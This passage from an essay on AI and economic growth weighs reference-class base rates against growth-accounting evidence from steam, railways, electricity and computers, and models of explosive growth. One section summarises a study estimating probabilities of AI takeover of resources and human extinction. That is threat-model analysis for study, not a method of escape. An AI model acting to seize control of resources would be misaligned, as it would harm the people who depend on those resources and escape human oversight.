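Davidson then averaged the three versions, giving an initial 10 percent weight to AGI being impossible and reducing the weight of any version that made success before 2020 likely. This gave an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1 to 18 percent) and a 20 percent chance by 2100 (range 5 to 35 percent).

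In this method, the effect of past failures depends on the starting estimate. Sixty-four years without AGI is strong evidence against a first-year chance of 1/10, but it barely affects a first-year chance of 1/1,000. The failures up to 2020 cannot by themselves justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 far below 5 percent, so anyone who put it that low must have believed from the start that AGI would take many centuries.

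Some of the inputs are out of date. Davidson cautiously assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Correcting this would raise the estimate. But Davidson also calculated that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 percent. Both corrections matter less than what AI systems can actually do, which the method deliberately leaves out. It made sense in 2021 to settle on a starting point before looking at that evidence, but someone who knows what current models can do learns little from a count of the years in which researchers failed to build AGI.

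The estimates are also for the arrival of AGI, not for a change in growth. If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and a 50 percent chance of then causing a growth transition, the chance of a transition through AGI is 10 percent.

### Weighting many classes at once

Davidson used four reference classes to set one number. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects dozens of estimates in six broad classes to get starting probabilities for two outcomes of superhuman AI: human extinction, and AI control of resources that people would otherwise use. The classes are the arrival of newly intelligent species, other proposed causes of human extinction, governments and corporations, earlier inventions, existing AI systems, and defective products.

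Freitas-Groff started with equal weights, reduced them for estimates that largely duplicated each other, and then gave more weight to classes that seemed clearly more relevant, with the most going to the class of intelligent species. Depending on how the classes are combined, the chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the expected share of resources under AI control ranges from 5 to 60 percent.

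In the species class, the base rate depends heavily on the denominator, even though the facts are not in dispute. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them. If humans are the only relevant case, the rate is 50 percent. Freitas-Groff also counted all eight living species of great ape as relevant cases. The other seven caused no known extinctions, so the average falls to 6 percent. Across 450 species of primate, it is 0.1 percent.

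One of the classes bears directly on growth. Freitas-Groff used a timeline of historic inventions to estimate the chance that a major one transforms the world, applying a rule like Laplace's but adding half an imaginary success instead of one. Counting only inventions that might have looked transformative beforehand, and grouping similar ones, gave 18 percent over fifty years. A much broader count gave 1.3 percent, and the weighted average was 14 percent. These figures are probably too high for a growth transition, because Freitas-Groff looked for changes on a par with the Industrial Revolution or the invention of writing, and writing did not visibly change the growth rate.

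Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. I give the second point more weight. The extinction estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but a reader can see that the high ones come from treating AI as a new species.

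### Why no class is the right one

Every event belongs to many classes, and the probability we assign it can depend on which class we use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and John Venn wrote about it in the nineteenth century. Suppose an insurer knows the death rates of 50-year-old smokers and 50-year-old marathon runners, and an applicant is both. In 1949 Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which here means 50-year-old smokers who run marathons. For cases where nobody has counted that group, he saw no formal solution except to collect more data.

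That advice is little help with AI. The narrowest class that fits is technologies able to do a large share of intellectual work, and its only member is AI, whose effect on growth isn't known yet. Any wider class includes technologies that differ from AI in ways that might matter.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects all the main accounts of probability, not just the frequency account, as many philosophers had thought. He argues that the others either have their own version of the problem or avoid it by failing to explain why probabilities should guide decisions. He concludes that conditional probability is the basic kind. On that view, a growth transition this century has a probability only given some description of the century. A forecaster can follow this view by always stating the description along with the number, as in "28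 percent, given only that output will double about four times".

### What deserves the name "outside view"

Forecasters often call the use of reference classes the outside view. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Inside vs. outside view* contrasts it with the inside view, which means predicting from the details of the case. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate when people apply both with equal skill.

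In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) complains that people now use "outside view" for almost anything, including extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20 percent of uses involve a reference class. He lists Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines among both the things people call outside views and the things they call inside views. His main worry is that people trust the other methods more than they should because reference classes have a good record. He recommends dropping the term and naming the method instead.

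A critical reviewer of the essay replied that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and that the distinction remains useful. The reviewer preferred a milder rule, that people should stop and say which method they mean. Kokotajlo called that version very sensible but stood by his own.

Kokotajlo reserves "reference class" for larger samples of closely similar cases and calls a comparison with few or weakly similar cases an analogy. By that standard, comparing AI with farming and industry is an analogy. The evidence that reference classes improve forecasts comes mostly from questions with many similar past cases, such as how long building projects take, so it offers little support for a base rate computed from two events thousands of years apart.

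### Karnofsky's burden of proof

Many people react to forecasts of transformative AI by saying that such an extreme claim needs extremely good evidence. Karnofsky had the same reaction at first and tried to work out what could justify it. He estimated a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the most important century in human history, in one sense or another. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, and only one can be the most important. The starting probability for this century is at most 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, it is below 1 in 10 million.

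Karnofsky replies that this century is visibly not a random draw. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. Growth at the present rate can continue for at most about 80 more centuries, so the period of fast growth must be a small part of a long history. Serious work on AI began less than a century ago, so the problem may take decades rather than millennia. He thinks these facts greatly raise the starting probability, even before any detailed look at AI.

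A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong the evidence must be to justify moving from a base rate to a higher probability. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three, or odds of 2 to 1. Davidson's 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, so to get from there to Karnofsky's estimate, the detailed evidence about AI has to be about 8 times more likely if transformative AI arrives by 2100 than if it doesn't. The factor is about 5 when starting from 28 percent per century and more than 100 when starting from 1.7 percent.

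One objection is that this century could contain transformative AI without being the most important century, since several more transitions might follow. That counts against Karnofsky's larger claim, about the most important century, but helps his smaller claim, about transformative AI, because 1 in 100,000 is then the wrong starting point for a forecast about growth.

A more damaging objection is that most of what makes this century unusual was also true of the last one. In 1926 a forecaster could have pointed to record growth, new sciences and the recent spread of electricity, but no third transition followed. People can find something exceptional about almost any century if they choose the criteria afterwards. A forecaster who counts in doublings of output has also already allowed for fast growth, so raising the estimate because growth is fast would count it twice.

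Karnofsky also cites Roodman's projection of explosive growth by mid-century as support, but it adds little because growth since 1960 has been slower than Roodman's model predicts. He accepts that steady recent growth is a good reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. He discloses that several of the reports he relies on were produced by Open Philanthropy, which he helped run at the time.

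Karnofsky is right that the burden of proof is nowhere near 100,000 to 1, but it is still substantial. The evidence has to be about AI itself, and it has to be 5 or 8 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

### Combining the classes

Every reference class has to yield a probability for the same event, such as a tenfold rise in world growth beginning within the next hundred years. The 8 percent per technology cannot be averaged with the 1.7 percent per century without an estimate of how many technologies there are per century.

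Reference classes that are nearly the same should share one weight. Counts over 10,000 and 12,000 years are a single class with two starting dates, and weighting them separately would double its influence. Otherwise, equal weights are a reasonable default unless the forecaster can explain in a sentence why different ones are better. Counting by output doublings has a better rationale than counting by centuries, because it allows for the growing number of people and ideas, but it depends on Hanson's estimates of Stone Age population, so equal weights on the two seem fair.

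The method of averaging also matters. The ordinary average of 1.7 and 28 percent is 15 percent. Freitas-Groff also used the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes the root, and here gives 8 percent. For the fifty-year extinction estimates, the two methods gave 3.8 and 0.03 percent respectively. The ordinary average is better when the classes are rival accounts of how transitions arise and the forecaster does not know which is right. If there is an even chance that the true rate is 28 percent, the overall chance must be at least 14 percent.

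A reasonable starting probability for a growth transition of any kind beginning within a century is about 15 percent, and the two reference classes give a range of 2 to 30 percent. For a given general-purpose technology, the starting probability is about 8 percent. Both estimates are weak, so good evidence about a particular technology should change them substantially.

Several signs suggest that someone picked a class to fit a conclusion:

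- The period starts or stops right next to an event that matters. The 12,000-year count has this fault, and so does a count that starts in 1870, just after growth had settled at its modern rate.
- The description of the class already contains the outcome. "Technologies that changed everything" will have a success rate near 100 percent.
- The list comes from hindsight. Historians remember steam and forget the inventions that people once expected to matter as much, so a fairer class would consist of technologies that people announced as revolutions while they were new.
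- A small change in the boundary changes the answer greatly, and the forecaster reports only one version.
- The forecaster would not accept the same class for another technology. Davidson's second class is a test of this kind: if the argument for AI works equally well for nine other technologies, and together they imply several transitions in the next few decades, the rate is too high.

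## Comparing with steam, railways, electricity and computers

Most general-purpose technologies did not bring about a growth transition, if the count of two in 24 is right. Economic historians have measured how much steam, railways, electricity and computers each added to growth. Anyone who expects AI to have a similar effect can start from those figures, but expecting a far larger effect requires an explanation of what makes AI different.

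### Growth accounting

Economists use growth accounting to divide the growth of output per worker among its sources. A new technology contributes in two ways: workers get more equipment, and the industry that supplies or uses the technology produces more from the same labour and equipment. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, adds the two:

contribution = (capital's share of income × growth of that capital per worker) + (industry's share of output × growth of its productivity).

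Between 1850 and 1870, the profits of British railways made up 2.1 percent of national income, and railway capital per worker grew 5.9 percent a year. Railway output was equal to 4.0 percent of the economy, and railway productivity grew 3.5 percent a year. The contribution was therefore

(2.1% × 5.9%) + (4.0% × 3.5%) = 0.12 + 0.14 = 0.26 percentage points a year.

Even a spectacular technology can have a modest effect on growth if the industry it improves is a small share of the economy. An industry that makes up 1 percent of the economy would have to double its productivity every year to add one percentage point to growth directly.

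The formula leaves out spillovers, the gains a technology makes possible in other industries, so economists have to estimate those separately. It also gives a gross figure. If Britons had not put their money into railways, they would have put some of it into canals or ships, which would also have added to growth. Britain would therefore probably have lost less than the 0.26 points of growth that came through railways.

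### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. With railways included, the contribution rose to 0.20 points in 1830–50 and peaked at 0.38 in 1850–70, when it made up about a third of the growth in output per worker.

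Steam contributed little at first because it was expensive. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. In 1830 Britain got 160,000 horsepower from steam, only as much as from water, and steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. Engineers later learned to build safe high-pressure boilers, which let engines burn less than half as much coal as Watt's for the same power, and the yearly cost fell to £8 by 1870. Even then, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

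Spillovers could make these figures too low. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) estimates an upper limit by crediting steam with all the productivity growth in cotton, wool and iron, which adds 0.22 percentage points a year for 1780–1860. This is generous to steam, because inventors designed the famous textile machines of the eighteenth century for other sources of power.

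Steam contributed 19 times as much to growth at its peak as it had in 1800–30. A small measured contribution from any technology, including AI, in its early years is therefore weak evidence about its later effect.

### Railways and social savings in America

In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel asked what it would have cost the United States in 1890 to do without railways. Economists call the answer the social saving, meaning the extra cost of doing the same work with the next-best technology. In Fogel's figures, moving a ton of freight one mile cost 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon. Railways were no cheaper than boats, so most of the gain went to places far from water. Moving a ton fifty miles cost $11.55 by wagon and 32 cents by rail.

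Fogel put the total at 2.7 percent of GDP. He regarded this as an upper limit, because without railways people would have shipped less instead of paying the full extra cost. He concluded that "no single innovation was vital for economic growth in the nineteenth century".

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, checked Fogel's result using land values. They mapped the cheapest routes between counties to work out each county's market access, meaning how cheaply it could trade with people elsewhere. Land can't move, so its price should rise if a railway makes its location more useful. They estimated that without railways, farmland would have lost value equal to 3.2 percent of GDP, which is close to Fogel's figure.

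Both methods assume that businesses already used so much labour, materials and capital that another dollar spent on them would produce only a dollar's worth of goods. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) found that this was far from true. In census records, manufacturers spent on average about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of sales. If a new railway led such a factory to increase its sales by $10, its costs rose by only $8, and the economy gained $2 that did not appear in freight bills or land prices.

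Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that without railways, American productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 percent lower, on top of the 2.7 percent loss Fogel estimated, if the population had stayed at its actual size. The loss rises to 27 percent if fewer immigrants would have come without railways. *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck, 2025) puts the loss at 24 percent even if Americans had dug the extra canals Fogel proposed.

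If a loss of 2.7 percent is spread over the sixty years to 1890, railways added 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. The combined 8.2 percent works out to 0.14 points a year, and 27 percent to about 0.5. The largest estimate is the least suitable for comparison with farming and industry, because much of the loss comes from people who, without railways, would have worked in Europe instead of the United States. The loss to world output would have been smaller. Still, Hornbeck and Rotemberg show that a technology can add more to growth than its social saving.

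### Electricity and computers

Crafts applied the method he used for steam to American figures for electricity and computers. The estimates for computers cover hardware, software and communications equipment.

| Technology | Period | Contribution, percentage points a year | Share of growth in output per person, worker or hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.02 | About 4% |
| Steam and railways, Britain | 1850–70 | 0.38 | About a third |
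| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Computers, United States | 1974–90 | 0.68 | 50% |
| Computers, United States | 1991–95 | 0.87 | 56% |
| Computers, United States | 1996–2001 | 1.79 | 74% |

The figures favour computers slightly. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which nobody has done for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds almost 0.2 points to the figures for computers before 1995. However, the figures for electricity include spillovers and those for computers don't, which biases the comparison towards electricity.

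British industrialisation raised the growth of output per person by 0.95 of a percentage point. Electricity contributed slightly more than that in the 1920s, and computers nearly twice as much in the late 1990s. Neither was a growth transition. A technology can contribute a lot to growth without raising the overall growth rate. On Crafts's figures, American output per person grew about 2.0 percent a year in 1899–1929 and 2.1 percent in 1919–29. Electricity contributed 0.4 points more in 1919–29 than over the full period, but other sources contributed less.

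Computers raised overall productivity growth, but only for about a decade. Growth in American output per hour rose from 1.54 percent a year in the early 1990s to 2.43 percent in 1996–2001, and computers account for the whole increase. By 2008–17, growth had fallen to 1.0 percent a year, below its rate in the early 1990s.

### Why electric motors paid off late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In *Computer and Dynamo*, David answered by comparing the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. Power companies opened their first commercial stations in the early 1880s, but American productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

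In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or waterwheel turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. When owners first bought electric motors, many used each one to turn a section of the old shaft, which drove a group of machines. This saved some energy but changed little else about the factory.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that factories could then be light, single-storey buildings because they no longer had to support heavy shafts. Owners could also place machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved straight through, and could change one department without shutting down the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, likewise judged the energy savings less important than the extra output from the same workers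 and equipment.

An owner usually had to build a new factory to get these gains, while the old one still worked. Suppose an old factory costs $100 a day to run, while a new one would cost $80 a day to run and $30 a day to pay for. The owner saves $10 a day by keeping the old factory, even though the new design is better. Once the old factory wears out and the owner has to pay for a replacement anyway, the new design is clearly the better choice.

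Electricity supplied just over half of the power in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

David and Wright credit changes in the labor market as well as electricity. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, after inflation, than a decade before. Employers responded by choosing workers more carefully and keeping them longer. This matters for the table because about 0.7 of electricity's 0.98 points in the 1920s are an estimated spillover, the productivity manufacturing gained from putting motors on individual machines. Without that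 spillover, electricity's contribution is about 0.3 points.

Steam had its largest effect about 80 years after Watt's patent, and electricity about 40 years after the first power stations. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) expects AI, like computers, to reach its largest effect sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, but only after firms have reorganised around it.

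The dynamo story is easy to misuse, because people can explain any disappointing technology by saying its payoff is still to come. The explanation is convincing for electricity because historians can identify what was missing and measure how quickly factories installed it. Someone who says AI is where electricity was in 1900 should be equally specific about what firms have yet to rebuild.

David's own forecast turned out half right. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), he called himself a cautious optimist and thought digital technology might well bring a strong recovery in productivity growth. A recovery had already begun, but it faded within a few years. By contrast, he credits the factory system that developed alongside electricity with supporting fast growth for decades after the Second World War.

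### Why growth stayed near 2 percent

American growth per person stayed near 2 percent through all these technologies, possibly because each new one replaced an older one whose effect on growth was running out. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models AI in a related way, as the latest stage of more than 200 years of automation.

DeLong, in *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, gives a rough numerical version for the world economy since 1870. Every thirty years, about a fifth of the economy becomes five times as productive, while the other four-fifths improve by about 25 percent. Average productivity therefore doubles:

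(0.8 × 1.25) + (0.2 × 5) = 2.

New technology transforms a different fifth of the economy in each generation, and growth stays at about 2.3 percent a year. On this account, a technology can transform a large part of the economy without raising the growth rate. If AI did to two-fifths of the economy what earlier technologies did to one-fifth, growth would rise to about 3.4 percent. For growth to reach 30 percent, the whole economy would have to become five times as productive about every six years.

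The steady 2 percent growth in output per person includes a long period when new technologies did not fully replace the old ones. In the estimates David reports, American total factor productivity grew about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966 and then only 0.04 percent a year until 1989. Growth in output per person slowed much less, partly because a larger share of Americans took paid jobs.

The other explanation follows from Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's point that industrialisation seems to have needed a cluster of technologies, so no single technology should have to match it. *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?* (1997) cites research by the economic historian Peter Temin showing that Britain led the world in rope, buttons, paper, pins and many other small industries as well as in cotton and iron. In Crafts's figures, steam, the technology people most associate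 with the industrial revolution, contributed almost nothing to British growth before 1830, and even at its peak contributed less than half of the 0.95-point rise. Since steam did not match industrialisation on its own, failing to do so is a poor reason to exclude AI.

This objection is right about the eighteenth century, but it helps the case for AI less than it seems to. Electricity, the combustion engine, industrial chemistry and computers also arrived alongside many smaller inventions, and together all the inventions since 1870 have only kept American growth at about 2 percent. AI does not have to match the whole of industrialisation by itself, but the combined contribution of all technologies has to rise well above its usual level and stay there.

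The two explanations are compatible. Industrialisation began a steady supply of new technologies, and later inventions have kept it going. Nobody can observe how fast the United States would have grown without electricity, so the evidence for replacement is indirect. Replacement is still the better starting point for a forecast, because it accounts for 150 years in which very large inventions did not change the growth rate.

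### Forecasts that put AI in this group

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, base their forecast for AI directly on the electricity and computer booms. As electricity spread in Europe, annual growth in output per hour rose by 1.3 percentage points, from 1.8 percent in 1899–1913 to 3.1 percent in 1921–32. American growth rose by 0.8 points, from 1.4 to 2.2 percent, when computers spread between 1996 and 2007. Aghion and Bunel therefore expect AI to add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year for a decade, after which the boost ends. Output per hour would then be 8 to 14 percent higher than it would otherwise be.

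This method attributes the whole rise in growth to electricity or computers, even if other causes contributed. Europe in the 1920s, for example, was also recovering from the First World War. Aghion and Bunel leave out 1914–20, which excludes the war but not the recovery.

Their other method multiplies four numbers: the share of the economy made up of tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks where using it would pay, the average saving in labour costs, and labour's share of the value produced. The economist Daron Acemoglu had used the same formula and got a tenth of their result, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out:

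| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect, as a share of the economy | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those where AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Each input differs by at most a factor of three, but the differences multiply. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision based on costs at the time, so using it means assuming that AI will not get cheaper over ten years. Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent accounts for computing costs falling 22 percent a year, which is more realistic.

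Like Fogel's, both calculations count only the direct saving in costs and assume that the rest of the economy already uses its resources efficiently. If cheaper intellectual work leads underused businesses to expand, as cheaper freight did, the gain could be several times larger than they estimate.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects AI to raise productivity growth less than computers did, mainly because people have to check what AI produces (*AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, 2026). Spreadsheets don't return made-up arithmetic and search engines don't return made-up sources, but AI output can be wrong in ways that look plausible. Someone with the relevant expertise therefore has to spend time checking it, which Frey calls the verification tax.

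Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to write a report, and AI can draft it in minutes, but the lawyer needs four hours to check the draft. However fast the drafting becomes, the lawyer can produce at most two and a half times as many reports unless the checking speeds up too.

Frey compares two experiments. Customer-support workers, whose tasks are standard and easy to assess, became about 14 percent more productive with an AI assistant. Experienced programmers working on their own projects became about 19 percent slower with AI tools, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting and reviewing. The programmers used tools from early 2025, so their result is weak evidence of how well current ones work.

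The argument about checking does not depend on that trial, but it does require that much work is hard to check and will stay that way. Frey estimates neither how much work is hard to check nor how long it will remain so. He accepts that AI can speed up work whose results are easy to test, and software can already test a good deal of code automatically. He is more convincing when he says that courts, insurers and regulators will be slow to change who is responsible for a result.

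*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* predicts large productivity gains, partly because generative AI will spread faster than earlier general-purpose technologies. But a tool that saves little time once people have checked its work will add little to output even if everyone uses it, so fast adoption does not answer Frey's argument.

Even Aghion and Bunel's highest estimate from past booms, 1.3 percentage points, would raise American growth per person only from about 2 percent to 3.3 percent a year for ten years, while a tenfold rise would take it to 20 percent. Forecasts like these cannot show that AI belongs with electricity and computers, because they rest on the assumption that it does. Aghion and Bunel say that their figures leave out the possibility that AI will automate the production of ideas, which could raise growth permanently.

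## Asking which limit on growth the technology removes

A forecaster has good reason to depart from a low base rate if a technology would do something that most others in its reference class did not. Farming and industrialisation each loosened what was then the main limit on growth. The main argument for grouping AI with them is that it would do the same by ending the economy's dependence on human labour.

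### From land to labour

Foragers lived on wild plants and animals, so the food an area yielded limited how many people could live there. Farming raised this limit by increasing the yield many times over, but did not remove it, because farmers still needed land. Once a region was full, each extra family had to work a smaller plot or poorer soil.

Industrialisation came much closer to removing the limit that land set on growth. The economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson fitted a growth model to centuries of English wages, population, rents and capital. Until about 1600, wages rose only when the population fell. Between 1750 and 1800 the population grew by about 45 percent, which in medieval England would have cut wages by more than a quarter. Wages stagnated instead, and after 1800 they grew more in 60 years than in the previous 200. Over the same period, more people and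 capital were competing for the same fields, which should have pushed rents far higher, but rents stayed almost flat. This suggests that the economy needed land less than before.

Coal is the most likely reason land became less important, as in Garfinkel's account, because mining coal takes far less land than growing firewood and fodder. Being near a coalfield helped European cities grow, but only after 1750. The steam engine can't explain the early part of the change, because steam added almost nothing to British growth before 1830. But people also burned coal in homes, kilns and furnaces. English productivity had been rising since about 1600, well before land became less important, so escaping the land limit probably sped up growth that had already begun.

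Labour is now the hardest input to expand. An economy can turn part of this year's output into more machines next year, but not into more workers. In Kremer's model, higher output did lead to more workers, because extra food allowed the population to grow. That link broke when richer people began having fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI able to do people's jobs would restore the link, since a company could then add workers by buying chips and robots.

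### Growth with and without a shortage of workers

A simple production function shows what difference this makes:

output = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labour, and A is the level of technology. If the number of workers stays the same, doubling capital multiplies output by only 2^0.3, or about 1.23, because a worker who already has one machine gets less use out of a second.

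Suppose an economy has capital worth 300 and produces 100 a year. It invests 25 percent of its output, and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. In the first year it adds 25 and loses 15, so capital grows by 3.3 percent. By the time capital reaches 600, output is only 123. The economy then invests 31 and loses 30, so growth has almost stopped, and only better technology or more workers can restart it.

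Now suppose machines can do everything workers do. Doubling the machines doubles output, so with capital of 600 the economy produces 200, invests 50 and loses 30. Capital grows by 3.3 percent again, and it keeps growing at that rate however large the economy becomes.

The brake has gone, but 3.3 percent is nowhere near explosive growth. When machines can do all the work,

growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − share of capital that wears out.

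For the economy to grow 30 percent a year with the same investment, each unit of capital would have to produce 1.4 units of output a year instead of a third of a unit. The speed of growth therefore depends on how much machine workers cost compared with what they produce.

Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimated that cost. They assumed that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that AI software could match its efficiency. At the hardware prices of the time, one machine worker would then cost about $15,000. In their model, growth passes 30 percent a year at that cost, even without improvements in technology, if the economy saves at least 20 percent of its output, an ordinary rate for a Western country.

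The result depends heavily on the guess about how many operations the brain performs. If the brain performs ten times as many, a machine worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. The price of computing hardware has been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate a little over eight years would offset the tenfold increase. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots, and a welding robot costs about $100,000.

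Another doubt is whether more machine workers would make people richer or just produce more of the same goods. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would be much harder to reach if AI couldn't speed up invention. But they argue that, if resources allowed, giving everyone in a country the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology.

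### When AI also does the research

Better technology raises output, and higher output can fund more research, which improves technology again. This loop already exists, but it has not made growth accelerate, because people do the research and ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that doubling research effort in the United States eventually raises total factor productivity by about 25 percent (a factor of 2^0.32).

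Whether growth accelerates depends on two exponents. The first, β, measures how much output rises when the economy doubles everything it can build. The second, r, measures how much productivity rises when it doubles research (Erdil and Besiroglu write r as λ/φ). Growth accelerates if

β + r > 1.

| | β | β + r, with r = 0.32 | Output after doubling everything the economy can build, and its research |
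|---|---|---|---|
| Only machines can be built | 0.30 | 0.62 | 1.5 times |
| Threshold | 0.68 | 1.00 | 2 times |
| AI can replace all labour | 1.00 | 1.32 | 2.5 times |

In the bottom row, output more than doubles when inputs double. The economy then has more to reinvest relative to its size, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and growth is hyperbolic. The threshold of 0.68 allows for some inputs that nobody can build, such as land and minerals.

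With r at 0.32, automating research alone would not be enough to make growth accelerate. If AI doubled research effort, productivity would rise by 25 percent. If that raised research effort by another 25 percent, productivity would rise by a further 7 percent, then by 2 percent, and the total gain would level off at about 39 percent. A feedback loop that consists only of research accelerates if r is above 1.

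Research on AI software may meet that condition. In the figures Davidson used, the computation needed for one image-recognition test halved about five and a half times while total AI research roughly doubled. That implies an r of more than 5, but the estimate comes from a single test, and researchers also had much more computing power for their experiments, so their effort does not account for all of the improvement.

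*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models two feedback loops. In the first, several research sectors help each other, as better chips help software researchers and better software helps chip designers. In the second, the economic loop, higher output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

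No real economy will produce infinite output, so the six years are better read as the time by which something outside the model would have to slow growth. The simulation also starts from the complete automation of software research, so it estimates what would follow from that achievement but not when AI will reach it. The result requires surprisingly little automation in the rest of the economy.

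Research has slow steps of its own. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) makes AI's effect depend on the share of research tasks it does, its productivity at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. If a new drug takes four years to design and six to test on patients, cutting the design time to zero still leaves six years of testing, so drugs arrive less than twice as fast. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite such bottlenecks as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

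### Tasks that stay hard to automate

Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They suggest that growth may depend more on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" than on what people do well. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones take up more of it. Farming is the standard example. Machines produce far more food than people once did, and people now spend a much smaller share of their money on food.

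Suppose people spend 80 of every 100 working hours making goods and 20 caring for each other, and want the two in fixed proportions. AI then makes work on goods ten times as productive but leaves care as it was. The same bundle of goods and care now takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, so output rises 3.6-fold. If AI makes work on goods ten times as productive again, the bundle takes 20.8 hours, and output rises by only another 35 percent. Care now takes 96 percent of working time. Even if goods took no work at all, output could not exceed five times its original level.

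In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. After several centuries they do nearly all tasks, but output grows at only about 2 percent a year. Workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive.

Erdil and Besiroglu use almost the same model to argue for explosive growth. If machines do all but a fraction f of tasks at negligible cost, output rises by a factor of

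f^((1 − ρ)/ρ),

where ρ is negative, and a more negative value means that a shortage in one task does more to hold back the others. With f at 10 percent and ρ at −1, output rises 100-fold. It may help to think of a product that goes through ten equally long stages, one after another. If nine of them become instant, each product takes a tenth of the time. If all the workers then move to the last stage, it goes ten times as fast as before. When people need everything in fixed proportions, as in the example of goods and care, the gain is only tenfold.

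These are gains in the level of output, so their effect on growth depends on how many years they take:

| Time for machines to take over 90 percent of tasks | Growth per year if output rises 100-fold | Growth per year if output rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 230 years | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 50 years | 9.6% | 4.7% |
| 15 years | 36% | 17% |

With ρ at −1, if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, they need 230 years to reach 90 percent, and growth is 2 percent, as in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues. Both sides can therefore accept the same growth theory and still disagree, because they expect machines to take over tasks at very different speeds. The bottom row is an upper limit, since the formula assumes the economy has as many machines as it could use. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most about 100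 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force.

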